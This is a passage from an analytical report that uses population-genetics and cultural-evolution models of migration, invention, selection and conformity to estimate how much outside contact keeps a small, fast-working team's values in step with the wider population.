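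Conservationists use the rule to keep genetic variety from disappearing within each population, and they accept differences in the frequencies of variants between populations. Schwartz and Mills (2005) describe one to ten migrants as enough to relieve inbreeding while still letting populations adapt to local conditions. Some divergence is therefore useful in conservation, and an F of 0.2 is acceptable. The team has to judge as ordinary people would, so it needs to prevent that divergence.

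The numbers from conservation also have to be doubled, because most animals carry two copies of each gene and a person holds only one version of an opinion. The conservation guideline of one to ten migrants per generation therefore corresponds to about two to twenty outside adoptions per renewal period in a large group. In a team of twenty, twenty outside adoptions would be every adoption the members made in that period.

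*Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* points out that the rule concerns the average frequency of a variant, so managers can't use it to tell whether the variant is present at all. Suppose 5% of the mainland holds a minority view. A random group of twenty has about a 36% chance of containing nobody who holds it. For a team whose F is 0.1, the chance is more than half, by a standard approximation. A satisfactory F therefore does not ensure that minority views are heard in the team's discussions, and if the organisers want them heard, they will have to bring them in deliberately.

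Some critics object to the assumption of a constant population. Vucetich and Waite (2000), in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management*, looked at 44 animal populations and found that about 60% fluctuated enough to need more than ten immigrants per generation, and about a quarter needed more than twenty. How fast a fluctuating group drifts depends largely on its smallest sizes. If a team of twenty dropped to five active members in one renewal period out of ten, it would drift like a steady team of about fifteen. If it dropped to five in every second period, it would drift like a steady team of eight. Nathan, Kanno and Vokoun (2017), in *Population demographics influence genetic responses to fragmentation*, considered stream populations and doubted that any single number could suit them all, because their demography varies so much.

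The most thorough criticism comes from Whitlock and McCauley, who objected to the common practice of measuring F and working backwards to the number of migrants. In one of their simulations, with 50 migrants and a sample of typical size, the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 11 to 283. Anyone who tried to infer a team's past contact from a single survey would face the same uncertainty. Organisers who set the amount of contact themselves are in a better position, since they can measure the gap directly, compare it with the prediction, and increase contact if the gap is too wide.

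Whitlock and McCauley group the unrealistic assumptions of the island model under five headings, and they don't all matter equally for a team.

The model assumes that all populations are the same size and contribute equally to the pool of migrants. This is harmless for a single team beside a vast mainland, which doesn't need other islands like itself. The model also ignores unequal influence within the group, which is a more serious problem, as the arithmetic for a leader shows.

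The model also assumes that migrants come from everywhere at random. In nature most come from nearby, which makes F higher than the island formula predicts. For a team, "nearby" means people like its members. If most of the outside material came from one country or profession, contact would keep the team in step with that part of the mainland, and the members might mistake that part for the whole.

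Contact also has to be even across topics. Whitlock and McCauley show that when some populations receive many migrants and others almost none, the average F is much higher than the average number of migrants would suggest. The same applies to the traits of a single team. Suppose members copy outsiders for 34% of their adoptions on half of the protected questions and never on the other half. The average contact share is still 17%. Given enough time, though, F falls to about 0.04 on the first half and rises to 1 on the second, which averages about 0.52. Frequent contact on science and sport would not make up for having none on loyalty or punishment.

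The half-times help us judge whether it is reasonable to assume equilibrium. For a small team, the assumption is reasonable for traits that members renew often. For slow-changing traits, the equilibrium formula overstates the gap, and therefore the contact needed to limit it.

The remaining two assumptions are that no variant has an advantage and that nobody invents new ones. Whitlock and McCauley note that selection can raise or lower F, and that selection can easily matter more than drift when migration is rare. A problem-solving team will invent answers all the time, and its members will prefer some of them to what they hear from outside.

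## Contact needed when the team invents or prefers its own ideas

A few outside adoptions per renewal period can hold back drift in a town as well as in a team, because chance has less effect in a larger group. Invention and preference don't weaken with size, so to offset them, contact has to supply a certain share of everything the members learn, however many members there are. If people invent 2% of the answers they adopt, a team of twenty produces a new answer about every two or three renewal periods, and a town of 2,000 produces forty in each. Four or five outside adoptions per period can offset chance in the town, but not forty inventions.

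### Tracing an answer to its origin

Ana's answer about a dead friend's letters came from Carl, who had it from Dana, and so on back. Sooner or later the chain reaches someone who copied an outsider or someone who thought the answer up. In any one renewal period the chance of the first is m and the chance of the second is u. Otherwise the chain goes back another period. Once the team has run long enough for the chains to end, the share of its answers that came from outside is

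m / (m + u)

If the organisers want 90% of the answers to come from outside, the contact share m must be nine times the invention share u. That means 18% contact when 2% of adoptions are inventions, and 45% when 5% are, which leaves half of adoptions for members to copy from one another. At 10% inventions, members could not copy one another at all, and above that the goal is impossible. With 2% inventions, the town of 2,000 needs the same 18% as the team, or 360 outside adoptions per renewal period, compared with 4.5 when chance was the only cause of divergence.

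These are long-run figures, and convictions that change slowly take a while to reach them. After a century without contact at a 2% invention rate, about 18% of the team's answers would be its own on a question members reconsider every ten years, and about 64% on one they reconsider every two.

An invention does harm only if it differs from what ordinary people think. Suppose members who work out their own answer choose variant A with probability Q, while a share P of the mainland holds it. The average distance between the team and the mainland is then

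u / (m + u) × (Q − P)

If Q equals P, the members' independent thinking doesn't change the average. If the mainland is evenly split and every member who thinks the question through chooses A, a team that meets the 90% goal will average 55% A, and a team that invents as often as it copies outsiders will average 75%.

### Why invention can lower F

Yeaman and colleagues' finding that invention makes groups more alike, as measured by F, seems to contradict all this. In their formula, invention reduces F exactly as contact does, changing the factor (1 − m)² to (1 − m)²(1 − u)². In a team of twenty with a contact share of 5%, F falls from 0.32 to 0.18 if the members also invent 5% of their answers, roughly as far as it would fall if contact doubled. A team with no outside contact would reach the working target of 0.1 if it invented 17% of its answers.

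Part of the explanation is that all the groups in the model invent from the same stock. In one version there is a single trait that people either have or lack, and every inventor invents that trait. In another, inventors choose from a fixed list of variants. Groups that never meet keep arriving at the same ideas, so the common stock has some of the same effect as a mainland. The model also compares each group with the average of all the groups, so F would not reflect a shift that they all made in the same direction.

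Inventions also make members of the same group differ from each other, which lowers F, as it did with the ten sayings. Yeaman and colleagues note that this happens even when nobody invents the same variant twice.

The assumption that inventions come from a common stock is doubtful for the team. Its members live at a pace nobody else has experienced, so they will invent answers to problems that other people don't face. With contact and invention both at 5%, Yeaman's formula gives a reassuring 0.18, even though the team has thought up half of its answers itself. Surveyors should therefore compare the team's average directly with the mainland's.

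The assumption that people invent from a common stock of ideas might still hold for some moral questions. If people who think hard about what to do with a dead friend's letters divide in much the same way wherever they live, then members who think for themselves will stay roughly in step. Yeaman and colleagues suggest looking for this in groups that live far apart. If people invent often, these groups should differ a lot in their genes but little in their culture. Human societies mostly show the reverse, so invention from a common stock probably doesn't govern most of their attitudes.

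### Answers the team prefers

Suppose everyone on the mainland thinks people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if asking them takes time. The team experiences a one-day wait for a reply as a hundred days. One member comes to think it acceptable to go ahead when the people concerned can't answer soon. Her colleagues, who are still waiting for replies, see her finish her work and easily accept the idea.

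Call the new norm A and the mainland's norm B, and let q be the share of the team that holds A. Members adopt A from a colleague 1 + s times as readily as they adopt B, so s is the advantage of A. With no outside contact, the share holding A after one renewal period would be q(1 + s) / (1 + sq), where the divisor makes the shares of A and B add up to one. Contact replaces a fraction m of the team's adoptions with the mainland's B, which gives

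q′ = (1 − m) × q(1 + s) / (1 + sq)

While A is rare, sq is close to zero, and each period multiplies A's share by about (1 − m)(1 + s). The share grows if that product is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Contact therefore eliminates A only if

m > s / (1 + s)

With less contact than this, A settles at a share of 1 − m(1 + s)/s.

| Advantage s | Contact share that eliminates A | Share of team holding A at 5% contact | Share holding A at 17% contact |
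|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% | 77% |

A contact share of 17%, which was enough to counter chance, also overcomes a team's mild preferences for its own norms. But with that much contact, about five members of a team of twenty still hold a norm with an advantage of 0.3, and most of the team holds one that members adopt twice as readily as its rival.

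The model comes from genetics. In 1930 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane considered an island where one variant of a gene does best and a continent that keeps sending another. Bürger and Akerman (2011), in *The effects of linkage and gene flow on local adaptation*, extended his model to two genes in continuous time. In their version, the local variant settles at 1 − m/s, where m is the migration rate and s is the variant's advantage, and it disappears once m reaches s. Their formula and the one used here nearly agree when s is small. They differ when s is 0.3, where theirs requires contact of 30%, because s is a growth rate in their model and a ratio between one renewal period and the next in this one.

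Strong local preferences can withstand a great deal of contact in nature. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration* describes sweet vernal grass at the Trelogan Mine in North Wales. Plants on the mine waste tolerate zinc and those in the meadow beside it do not, although seed and pollen must cross between them constantly. The same chapter allows an estimate of s for desert pocket mice, which are dark on an old lava flow and mostly pale elsewhere. At one pale site, the variant for dark fur has a frequency of 3%, and about 0.07% of the mice in each generation are migrants from the lava. So little migration can keep the variant at 3% only if selection against it is weak, and dividing 0.07% by 3% gives a disadvantage of about 2.3%. Surveyors who knew a team's contact share could similarly estimate its preferences from the number of members who held an opinion that the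 mainland rejects.

A preferred norm also takes time to spread, and in a small team it may disappear by chance first. If one member in twenty holds a norm with an advantage of 0.3 and the team has no outside contact, the norm would typically reach about 42% of the team after ten renewal periods, provided chance did not remove it early. With an advantage of 0.05, it would rise from 5% to 8%. By the standard approximations, a norm that starts with a single member eventually takes over the whole team a little over 40% of the time if its advantage is 0.3, and 11% of the time if its advantage is 0.05, compared with 5% for a norm with no advantage. Larger groups are less likely to lose a favoured norm by chance once a few dozen people hold it, so preference spreads norms more reliably there.

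The threshold in the table applies when the mainland rejects A entirely. If the mainland is evenly split, contact brings in A as well as B, and the team always leans towards A, which it prefers. At an advantage of 0.3 and 17% contact, about 73% of the team would hold A. The typical gap at the working target is 16 points. Keeping the average within 16 points of an even split takes about 26% contact, and that leaves no room for chance to add to the gap.

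A team's preference for an idea doesn't pull it away from everyone else if they share that preference. Yeaman and colleagues point out that selection reduces the differences between groups when they all favour the same variant and increases them when they favour different ones. A fast team and everyone else presumably share most of their likes and dislikes. The norms to watch are those where speed itself changes what is convenient, such as how long to wait for other people or how soon a promise lapses.

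### What it says, what it pays and who holds it

The advantage s can come from the content of an idea, because some beliefs are easier to remember than their rivals or more flattering to the people who hold them. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* reviews evidence that such biases grow as people repeatedly pass a belief on, and that they can produce stable local traditions on their own. An advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds of holding an opinion by more than eleven over fifty renewal periods, and a fast team can renew its slang or its more casual opinions fifty times in a year.

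A preference for an idea can also come from its payoff. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* compares copying successful people to natural selection, and copying more or less at random to genetic drift. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* models payoff-biased copying in a simulation of 128 groups. Each person meets a member of another group with probability m and a member of their own group otherwise. A person who earns w_i copies the person they meet, who earns w_j, with probability w_j / (w_j + w_i).

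This rule gives the same threshold for the team as before. If a member who holds A earns 1 + s for every 1 that a holder of B earns, inside or outside the team, A survives unless m exceeds s/(1 + s). But m now counts meetings with outsiders, and many of those meetings end without copying, because a member who is doing well sees little reason to copy someone doing less well. Organisers who counted meetings as adoptions would overestimate how much the team was taking in.

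Payoffs inside the team also leave out effects on outsiders. When a member stops waiting for replies, her colleagues can see the time she saves but not the harm to the people she no longer consults.

Prestige is a less direct guide to a good idea than payoff, since people who admire someone tend to copy opinions unrelated to what they admire. A widely copied leader speeds up drift even if the leader's opinions are a random sample. If members admire colleagues for getting things done, and those colleagues tend to be impatient, prestige will push the whole team towards impatience.

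Prestige can also work in favour of contact. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, describes how people may adopt another ethnic group's norms because its members seem more successful or prestigious than their own. They can do this without meeting those members, as long as they know the norms, so reading could be enough for the team. But this depends on whom the team admires, and a team that does a century of work in a year may not see outsiders as more successful.

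The best-known model of such copying between groups is by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), they showed that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly to other groups when people imitate successful neighbours. In the blog post *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins asks why such a norm should catch on in a new group unless it also benefits the individuals who adopt it. It probably does benefit them once enough people follow it. Copying from a visibly better-off group can bring the norm to that point, after which it sustains itself. *Interethnic Interaction* suggests that early Christian norms of mutual aid may have spread this way, and adds that the mechanism works for any norm people wish to copy, whether or not it benefits the group.

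When people copy success, contact spreads the norms of whoever seems to be doing better, so it doesn't always pull a small group towards a large one. If the team looked more successful, its norms could spread to the mainland even though it has only twenty people, since in Boyd and Richerson's model a norm can start in a single group and spread through all the rest.

### What contact costs

A team that takes a fifth or more of its ideas from outside has less reason to be separate. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) simulated 600 people who accumulated inventions, and varied the number of groups they lived in.

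Inventions formed a branching tree. Each could lead to either of two better ones, so an early choice closed off the other branches. In each time step, a person had a 0.5% chance of improving on the most complex item they knew. Everyone then copied the other members of their group, with errors more likely for complex items, and each person had a 1% chance of spending the next step with another group. The crucial setting was how many different items a person had to know before improving on a complex one. For an item of complexity five, one condition set no minimum, a second required at least eight, and a third at least thirteen. In the second and third conditions, nobody could keep going along a single branch.

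When variety made no difference, the undivided population of 600 did best, because more people saw each invention and it was less likely to be lost. When inventors needed some variety, five groups of 120 did best. When they needed a lot, ten groups of 60 did best, because people in the undivided population had copied each other until they had no different ideas left to combine. Sixty groups of ten never did well, because groups that small kept losing their complex items. The gain from separation also shrank as Derex and colleagues raised the chance of visiting another group from 1% to 10%.

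Other work supports this. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a simulation of three populations, rare migration set off bursts of new tools while the populations stayed distinct. When migration became a hundred times more frequent, they came to resemble one large population. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and computer-controlled players build virtual artefacts together, and large, partially connected populations produced the most complex ones. Historical evidence is weaker but consistent. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Go openings were most diverse after the Second World War, when players belonged to many small communities, and became less varied as players gathered into fewer, larger ones. The internet and strong Go programs arrived over the same period, so community size can't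 be the only explanation.

These results support having several partly separate groups more than isolating any one of them. The separate groups in the simulations gained from each other's discoveries, and a single group of twenty is closer in size to the groups of ten that kept forgetting things. Good records would protect a real team from much of that loss. The mainland would probably benefit most from the team's isolation, because it could combine the team's unusual methods with its own.

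### Separate methods, shared values

Contact would do little harm if the team could diverge in its methods and still stay in step on values. Organisers could in principle limit outside advice about the work while supplying plenty of outside opinion on moral questions. Derex and colleagues note that specialists already do something like this. Physicists and biologists can read the same internet and share a society's laws and manners while pursuing different lines of research.

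Members pick up methods and values from the same people, and Bürger and Akerman's model of two genes shows how one variant can protect another. Suppose a working method has an advantage of 0.3, a norm that tends to go with it has an advantage of 0.05, and members separate the two at a rate of 0.1 per renewal period by learning the method from one colleague and the norm from another. On its own, the norm would disappear at a contact share of 5%. Alongside the method, it survives contact of up to 17.5%, as long as the outside alternatives also arrive as a pair. If members always learned the method and the norm together, the two advantages would add, and removing either would take 35% contact.

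Larger sets of ideas resist outside contact even better, up to a point. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* reports that when many locally favoured variants resist migration together, they decline little as migration increases, then collapse past a threshold. Selection removes newcomers' variants as a set, before they can mix with local ones. The cultural equivalent would be a team whose members judged each outside opinion by how well it fitted everything else they believed. *Migration Thresholds Govern Allele Collapse Under Repeated Gene Flooding*, another genetic simulation, found a similarly abrupt change. Local variants usually survived when migrants made up less than 10 to 15% of breeders and almost always vanished above 15 to 20%. Those percentages depend on the genetics and are a poor guide to opinions. The abruptness is more relevant,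 because organisers who raised contact gradually might see no effect and conclude that contact didn't work.

In Bürger and Akerman's model, it can take less contact to keep a pair of local variants from becoming established than to remove them later. For two norms that each have an advantage of 0.3 and that members separate at a rate of 0.3, contact of just over 30% keeps the pair out, while removing it once established takes about 34%. The difference is small here, but it favours starting contact when the team starts.

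The norm of not waiting for slow outsiders is an especially awkward case because it is both a working method and a moral position. A team free to choose its own methods could adopt it, and every member who did would ask outsiders fewer questions.

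## Contact needed when members copy the majority

Once most of the team had stopped waiting for slow outsiders, the rest might stop too, just because most of their colleagues had. Researchers call this conformist transmission, which means adopting the majority's variant more often than its share of the group would predict. If 70% of a group holds variant A, someone who copies a random member adopts A 70% of the time, and a conformist adopts it more often.

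Conformity favours whichever answer is already common in the team, whereas convenience favours one particular answer. The effect of conformity therefore depends on the team's history. It keeps the team close to outsiders' practice while most members agree with them, but keeps it away once most members disagree.

### Copying from three colleagues

Boyd and Richerson proposed the standard rule in 1985. Each member looks at the current answers of three colleagues chosen at random. If all three agree, the member adopts their answer. If they split two to one, the member adopts the majority's answer with probability 2/3 + a/3, where a is the strength of conformity. When a is 0, this is the same as copying one of the three at random, and when a is 1, the member always follows the majority.

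Let q be the share of the team that holds A. The chance that a member adopts A is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)(2/3 + a/3) + 3q(1 − q)²(1/3 − a/3)

The first term covers samples in which all three colleagues hold A, the second those in which two do, and the third those in which one does. The sum simplifies to

q + a q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The term after the plus sign is the effect of conformity. It is positive when more than half the team has A and negative when less than half does. It is zero at an even split, because a member is then as likely to meet a majority for B as a majority for A.

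Suppose fourteen of the twenty members (70%) hold A, everyone on the mainland holds B, the contact share is 10%, and a is 0.5. Contact replaces a tenth of the team's answers with B, which leaves A at 63%. A member who then looks at three colleagues finds three holders of A 25% of the time, two 44% of the time, one 26% and none 5%. Members who find two adopt A with probability 5/6, and members who find one adopt it with probability 1/6. A rises to 66%, so conformity restores about three of the seven percentage points that contact removed.

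Over the next four rounds A falls to 62%, 57%, 52% and 45%. From then on B is the majority answer, so conformity and contact both help remove A. With 5% contact instead of 10%, A would rise from 70% to about 89% and stay there.

### The contact that overcomes conformity

Two thresholds follow algebraically from the rule. They were derived for this report, and nobody has tested them on a real team. They also ignore chance, so they describe large groups better than small ones.

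In the first case, everyone on the mainland holds B and everyone in the team has switched to A. Contact reduces A's share from q to x = (1 − m)q. Conformity then multiplies x by 1 + a(1 − x)(2x − 1). The product (1 − x)(2x − 1) is largest when x is 3/4, where it equals 1/8, so conformity can never multiply A's share by more than 1 + a/8. The team returns to B if contact removes more than that in each renewal period, which means

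m > a / (8 + a)

The threshold is 2.4% when a is 0.2 and 11% when a is 1.

In the second case, the mainland is evenly split and the team should be too. Let d be the gap between the team's share and one half. Contact reduces the gap to (1 − m)d. While the gap is small, q(1 − q) is close to 1/4 and 2q − 1 equals 2d, so conformity multiplies the gap by about 1 + a/2. A small gap closes only if

m > a / (2 + a)

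This gives a threshold of 9% when a is 0.2 and 33% when a is 1. Below the threshold, any small lean grows until the team has a settled majority. With 5% contact and an a of 0.2, about 86% of the team ends up on the side it first leaned toward.

Keeping a team divided takes more contact than bringing back a team that has switched, because contact with a divided mainland brings in support for both sides. If the mainland favours A by 60% to 40%, dislodging a team majority for B takes about 5% contact when a is 0.2 and 22% when a is 1. Above that threshold, conformity still exaggerates the mainland's lean. When a is 0.2 and contact is 17%, about 69% of the team would hold A, compared with 60% of the mainland.

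Members who look at more colleagues need more outside contact, because they can tell more reliably which answer is ahead. In Mesoudi's example, three variants start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. When a is 1, the leading variant rises in one step to 71.5% if people look at ten others, and to 99% if they look at a hundred.

| Strength of conformity (a) | Returning a switched team to a unanimous mainland: 3 colleagues | 7 colleagues | Keeping a team split with a divided mainland: 3 colleagues | 7 colleagues |
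|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 11% | 20% | 37% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 33% | 54% |

For a group of a thousand, these figures are far above the roughly 0.45% needed to offset chance alone. Mild conformity with three colleagues raises the contact needed on a divided question to 9%, or about ninety outside adoptions per renewal period instead of four or five. Like the effects of invention and preference, the effect of conformity doesn't weaken as a group grows.

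A team of twenty already needs 17% contact to counter chance, which is more than most of the thresholds for mild conformity. But the team needs more contact when members also conform, because conformity enlarges any lean that chance produces. By a rough calculation for an evenly split question, conformity of a = 0.2 raises the typical gap at 17% contact from 19 percentage points to about 22. Bringing it back to 19 would take about 23% contact.

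### Preventing a change and reversing one

A new norm starts as a minority opinion, and conformity works against minorities. While A is rare, each renewal period multiplies its share by about 1 − a, in addition to the effects of contact and of any advantage. With an advantage of 0.3 and no conformity, keeping A out took contact of 23%. With an a of 0.2, the condition for A to spread becomes

(1 − m)(1 + s)(1 − a) > 1

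and contact of about 4% is enough to keep it out.

Removing the same norm after the team has adopted it takes about 12% contact. Between those two figures, the outcome depends on how many members held the norm at the start. At 10% contact, the norm would disappear from a team in which three members held it, but a team that had already adopted it would keep it, with about 64% of members in favour. So even if 10% contact has kept one team in step, an organiser cannot assume that it would bring another back.

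Permanent outsiders who keep the mainland's answer can act as a committed minority. If members can copy Z such outsiders as well as one another, the outsiders' share of the people available to copy, Z/(N + Z), replaces m in the first threshold. To move a fully conformist team of twenty away from a unanimous A, that share must exceed 11%, which takes at least three outsiders.

The change would be slow at first. With three outsiders, and ignoring chance, about 95% of the members would still hold A after one renewal period and 75% after ten. A would lose its majority in the sixteenth period, and by the twentieth almost nobody would hold it. If members renewed the trait every two years, the organisers would see only modest change in the first twenty years of the team's time and might decide that the outsiders weren't helping. In a real team of twenty, chance could speed up or delay the change.

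### Models of conformity and migration

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, argue that conformity could explain why cultural boundaries last for many generations even though people intermarry and influence each other across them.

Mesoudi measured how much conformity this would take. His first model adds conformity to the island model. It starts with five large groups, each unanimous for a different variant, so F is 1. In each time step, people move between groups, and then everyone, including newcomers, may switch variants after looking at several others in their current group.

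Without conformity, cultural differences between groups disappear within 300 steps at 1% migration, within 30 at 10%, and within 10 at 30%. A little conformity preserves a good deal of the difference, measured here by F, with a as the strength of conformity. When people look at five others and 1% migrate, F stays at about 0.35 if a is 0.02 and at about 0.87 if a is 0.1. At 10% migration, an a of 0.2 is enough to keep F at 0.35.

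The number of people each person looks at matters more as migration rises. At 1% migration, looking at three people works as well as looking at more, because nearly everyone in a group still agrees. At 30%, looking at three preserves no differences between groups even when a is 1, while looking at more can preserve some. Above 50%, conformity cannot preserve the differences at any strength.

Mesoudi also modeled people mixing mainly with those who already agree with them. This weakens conformity, since a person who sees only one opinion has no majority to copy over a minority. In a team, members who held the mainland's view and spent their time together would be more likely to keep it but less likely to spread it to others.

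His second model, of cooperation, resembles a team that has moved away from its mainland. A group made up entirely of cooperators is surrounded by a much larger population of defectors, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. The supply of defectors never runs out. In the main runs, each cooperator gives up 0.2 to create a benefit of 1 that the whole group shares. Cooperators also punish defectors. A defector loses up to 0.5 when nearly everyone cooperates, and each punisher loses up to 0.1. With these numbers, cooperators do better than defectors when they make up more than half the group. Outsiders move in faster when the group is better off, up to a maximum of 10% per step.

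With neither conformity nor copying of success, cooperation declines to almost nothing over several thousand steps. With conformity at a = 0.1, it disappears in about a hundred steps, because once most people defect, conformity leads others to defect too. When people look at five others, an a of about 0.4 is enough to preserve cooperation. In most runs, the group either keeps cooperation above 80% or loses it entirely.

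In this model, copying successful people has much the same effect as conformity, provided that punishment is severe. Cooperators do better when they are common, so people who copy success copy the majority. Team members could therefore get stuck with a norm without wanting to conform, if colleagues punished anyone who broke it.

*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* supports only part of the optimistic reading of Mesoudi's result. In its model, too, conformity can make cooperation stable within a group, but it tends to stop cooperation from spreading between groups because a cooperative newcomer is in the minority. Conformity also affects behaviour that is most useful when only some people do it. A team might work best with a few members who question every result and many who build on those results, and conformity could push everyone into the same role.

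None of these figures from Mesoudi is a contact rate for the team. His groups are large enough that chance has no effect, and he starts them different to test whether migration makes them alike. In his first model, a team that began in step with everyone else would stay in step without any contact, because nothing in the model creates differences. The F of 0.35 measures how much difference can remain between existing societies with 10% migration, so it is relevant only once the team has diverged.

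Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging theory and data*, added birth, death, invention and chance. They simulated 30 groups of 100 people. Each learner looked at thirty people in their group and chose a variant with probability proportional to the number of them holding it, raised to a power θ. If the thirty split 18 to 12, a learner picks the majority variant 60% of the time when θ is 1, which is random copying, 64% when it is 1.4, and 69% when it is 2.

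When θ was 1, the initial differences between groups faded even without migration. A θ of 1.4 preserved them if nobody moved, but a θ of 2 was necessary when 20% of people moved each year. Doubling migration from 10% to 20% reduced F most when conformity was of intermediate strength. More migration hardly mattered under random copying because F was already so low, and strong conformity preserved the differences despite it. Similarly, in a model of animals by Somveille et al. (2018), traditions ended up local or spread everywhere depending on how strong conformity was compared with movement.

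Deffner and colleagues also tested whether a researcher could infer from F the process that produced it. They generated an F with known settings and searched 100,000 simulated datasets for the closest matches. When the original population copied at random with 30% migration, about two thirds of the best matches had people avoiding common variants with 20% migration. When the population was conformist, the method correctly ruled out random copying but could not tell a θ of 2 from a θ of 3. Surveyors who knew only the team's F would therefore have trouble estimating how conformist its members were. Records of who consulted whom and what each then adopted would be much more informative. With such records from a simulated thirty-year study, Deffner and colleagues could estimate the strength of conformity directly.

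Even detailed records of what people do can make independent learning look like conformity. In *The illusion of conformity*, a simulation of animals balancing competition against the risk from predators, groups looked conformist although each animal learned only by trial and error. Similarly, twenty people under the same deadline might all stop waiting for replies because each had discovered separately that it saved time. The thresholds for conformity would not apply to them, because their agreement would have come from a shared preference.

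### How conformist people are

The thresholds depend heavily on *a*, and researchers disagree about its value. Mesoudi thinks migrants' attitudes shift fast enough to imply more conformity than is needed to preserve national differences. He calls the comparison loose, because nobody has established that migrants change by following a majority. They might copy parents, teachers or celebrities, or adopt whatever seems beneficial. He adds in the University of Exeter's *Even a little "acculturation" preserves differences between societies* that it is unclear whether they change through schooling, the mass media or contact at work.

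*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* reviews experiments on conformity. Some found conformity in adults, including adults who knew that the right answer might have changed since the people they were copying learned it. A 2009 study found none. In one study, children of three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, and by seven they were strongly conformist, but another found no significant conformity until the early teens.

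One argument for expecting people to be conformist is evolutionary. Henrich and Boyd simulated populations whose members could learn from experience or from others, in environments that differed from place to place and sometimes changed without warning. Genes set how much each individual relied on others and how conformist it was. At the start, almost nobody copied others. Across 152 runs, a strong reliance on learning from others never evolved without conformity, provided there was at least a little migration. Conformity stayed near its maximum at migration rates from 1% to 45%. It helped newcomers in particular, because the most common behaviour in a place usually works there.

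The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had objected that conformity strong enough to preserve group differences would also stop a group from adopting better behaviour when conditions changed. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, conformity evolved anyway, because individuals who learned from experience kept introducing the better behaviour. Strong conformity declined only when conditions changed very often. But later models cited in *Norm reinforcement* support moderate conformity that other information can override. In one of them, conformity strengthened during stable periods until the population could no longer adapt to the next change and tended towards extinction.

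Shared preferences may also weaken conformity. *Norm reinforcement* cites a 2020 model in which even a bias common to everyone tended to override conformity, so that groups converged on the answer people were predisposed to like. The three-colleague rule gives a similar result. If people everywhere adopt B (1 + s) times as readily as A, a few members who hold B can win over a team that has settled on A whenever (1 + s)(1 − a) is greater than 1. At an a of 0.2, an s of just over 0.25 is enough, with only the little contact needed to introduce B. A norm that its own members dislike is therefore unlikely to last long in a team that conforms mildly.

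Henrich and Boyd also consider other reasons why neighbouring groups stay different, including different surroundings. As a counterexample they describe the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle herders of southern Sudan who lived in similar country with the same technology. The Dinka kept about nine cows for each bull and the Nuer two, and the Nuer organised themselves by descent through the male line over much larger areas. After 1820 the Nuer conquered and settled Dinka land. More than a century later many Dinka had taken up Nuer ways, but no Nuer had become Dinka. Surroundings could hardly explain a difference that outlasted the move, but they might explain more in the fast team, whose pace of life nobody else shares.

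Groups can also stay different because each has developed its own solution to a problem and switching would be difficult. European shipbuilders relied on a heavy keel, while the Chinese reinforced flat-bottomed hulls with crosswise bulkheads. When sailors from the two traditions later met regularly, neither adopted the other's hull, because their carpentry, supplies and seamanship had developed around their own. A team's working methods could become fixed in the same way, and outside contact that only showed members an alternative would not make switching easier.

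The strength of conformity, *a*, may also change while the team is running. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2021), in *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*, note that most models hold it constant, although evidence suggests that it can vary over time. For an evenly split question, this variation changes the threshold only modestly. If *a* alternated between 0 and 1, the team would need contact of about 18% to stay split, compared with 20% at a steady 0.5. A lasting rise in *a* would have a much larger effect. Mesoudi suggests that people may learn how conformist to be from those around them, in which case a team could drift towards conformity as it could towards any other trait.

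### Questions with many answers, and members who resist the majority

When a question has many answers, a conformist team can settle on one that few members held at the start. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* models traits of this kind, such as baby names and pottery motifs. When each person looks at three others, the variant that was most common at the beginning eventually replaces all the rest. If five of twenty members began with the same saying about the good life and the other fifteen each had their own, the shared saying would tend to win. The model leaves out chance, which in a team of twenty might remove the leading answer early. Contact with a mainland that has a great variety of answers would bring lost ones back.

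Moral opinions often come in degrees, but most models treat variants as unordered labels (Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues, 2024, *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*). Models that did place answers on a scale commonly defined conformity as a preference for the average. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) instead defined it as a preference for clusters of common answers, and this version fitted data on human decisions better under many conditions.

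The difference matters for a divided team. If ten members rate taking a bribe as 2 on a ten-point scale of wrongness and the other ten rate it as 9, members who conform to the average would move towards 5.5, a rating nobody had given. Members who conform to clusters would gather around 2 or around 9. If the mainland were divided in the same way, a team that ended at 9 would have lost the view held by half the mainland, and its average would have risen by 3.5 points. A team that ended at 5.5 would match the mainland's average but agree with neither half, so surveyors would need to compare the whole spread of answers.

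Some people prefer unpopular answers, which the three-colleague rule represents with a negative a. This anticonformity helps on an evenly split question, because it pulls the team back towards the middle without any contact, but on a question where the mainland is unanimous it pulls the team away, because a rare answer gains share for as long as it is rare. At an a of −0.2, contact must exceed about 17% to keep the rare answer out. At 5% contact, about a third of the team would come to hold a view that nobody on the mainland holds. This could well happen in a team chosen for original thinking.

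A person who looks at more than three others can follow a narrow majority but go against an overwhelming one, or do the reverse. With these larger samples, strong anticonformity can make opinions cycle regularly or change chaotically, and conformity sometimes fails to keep groups different when people move between them. The formulas for the team assume the same a for every size of majority, so they would be unreliable if members' tendency to conform depended on the majority's size.

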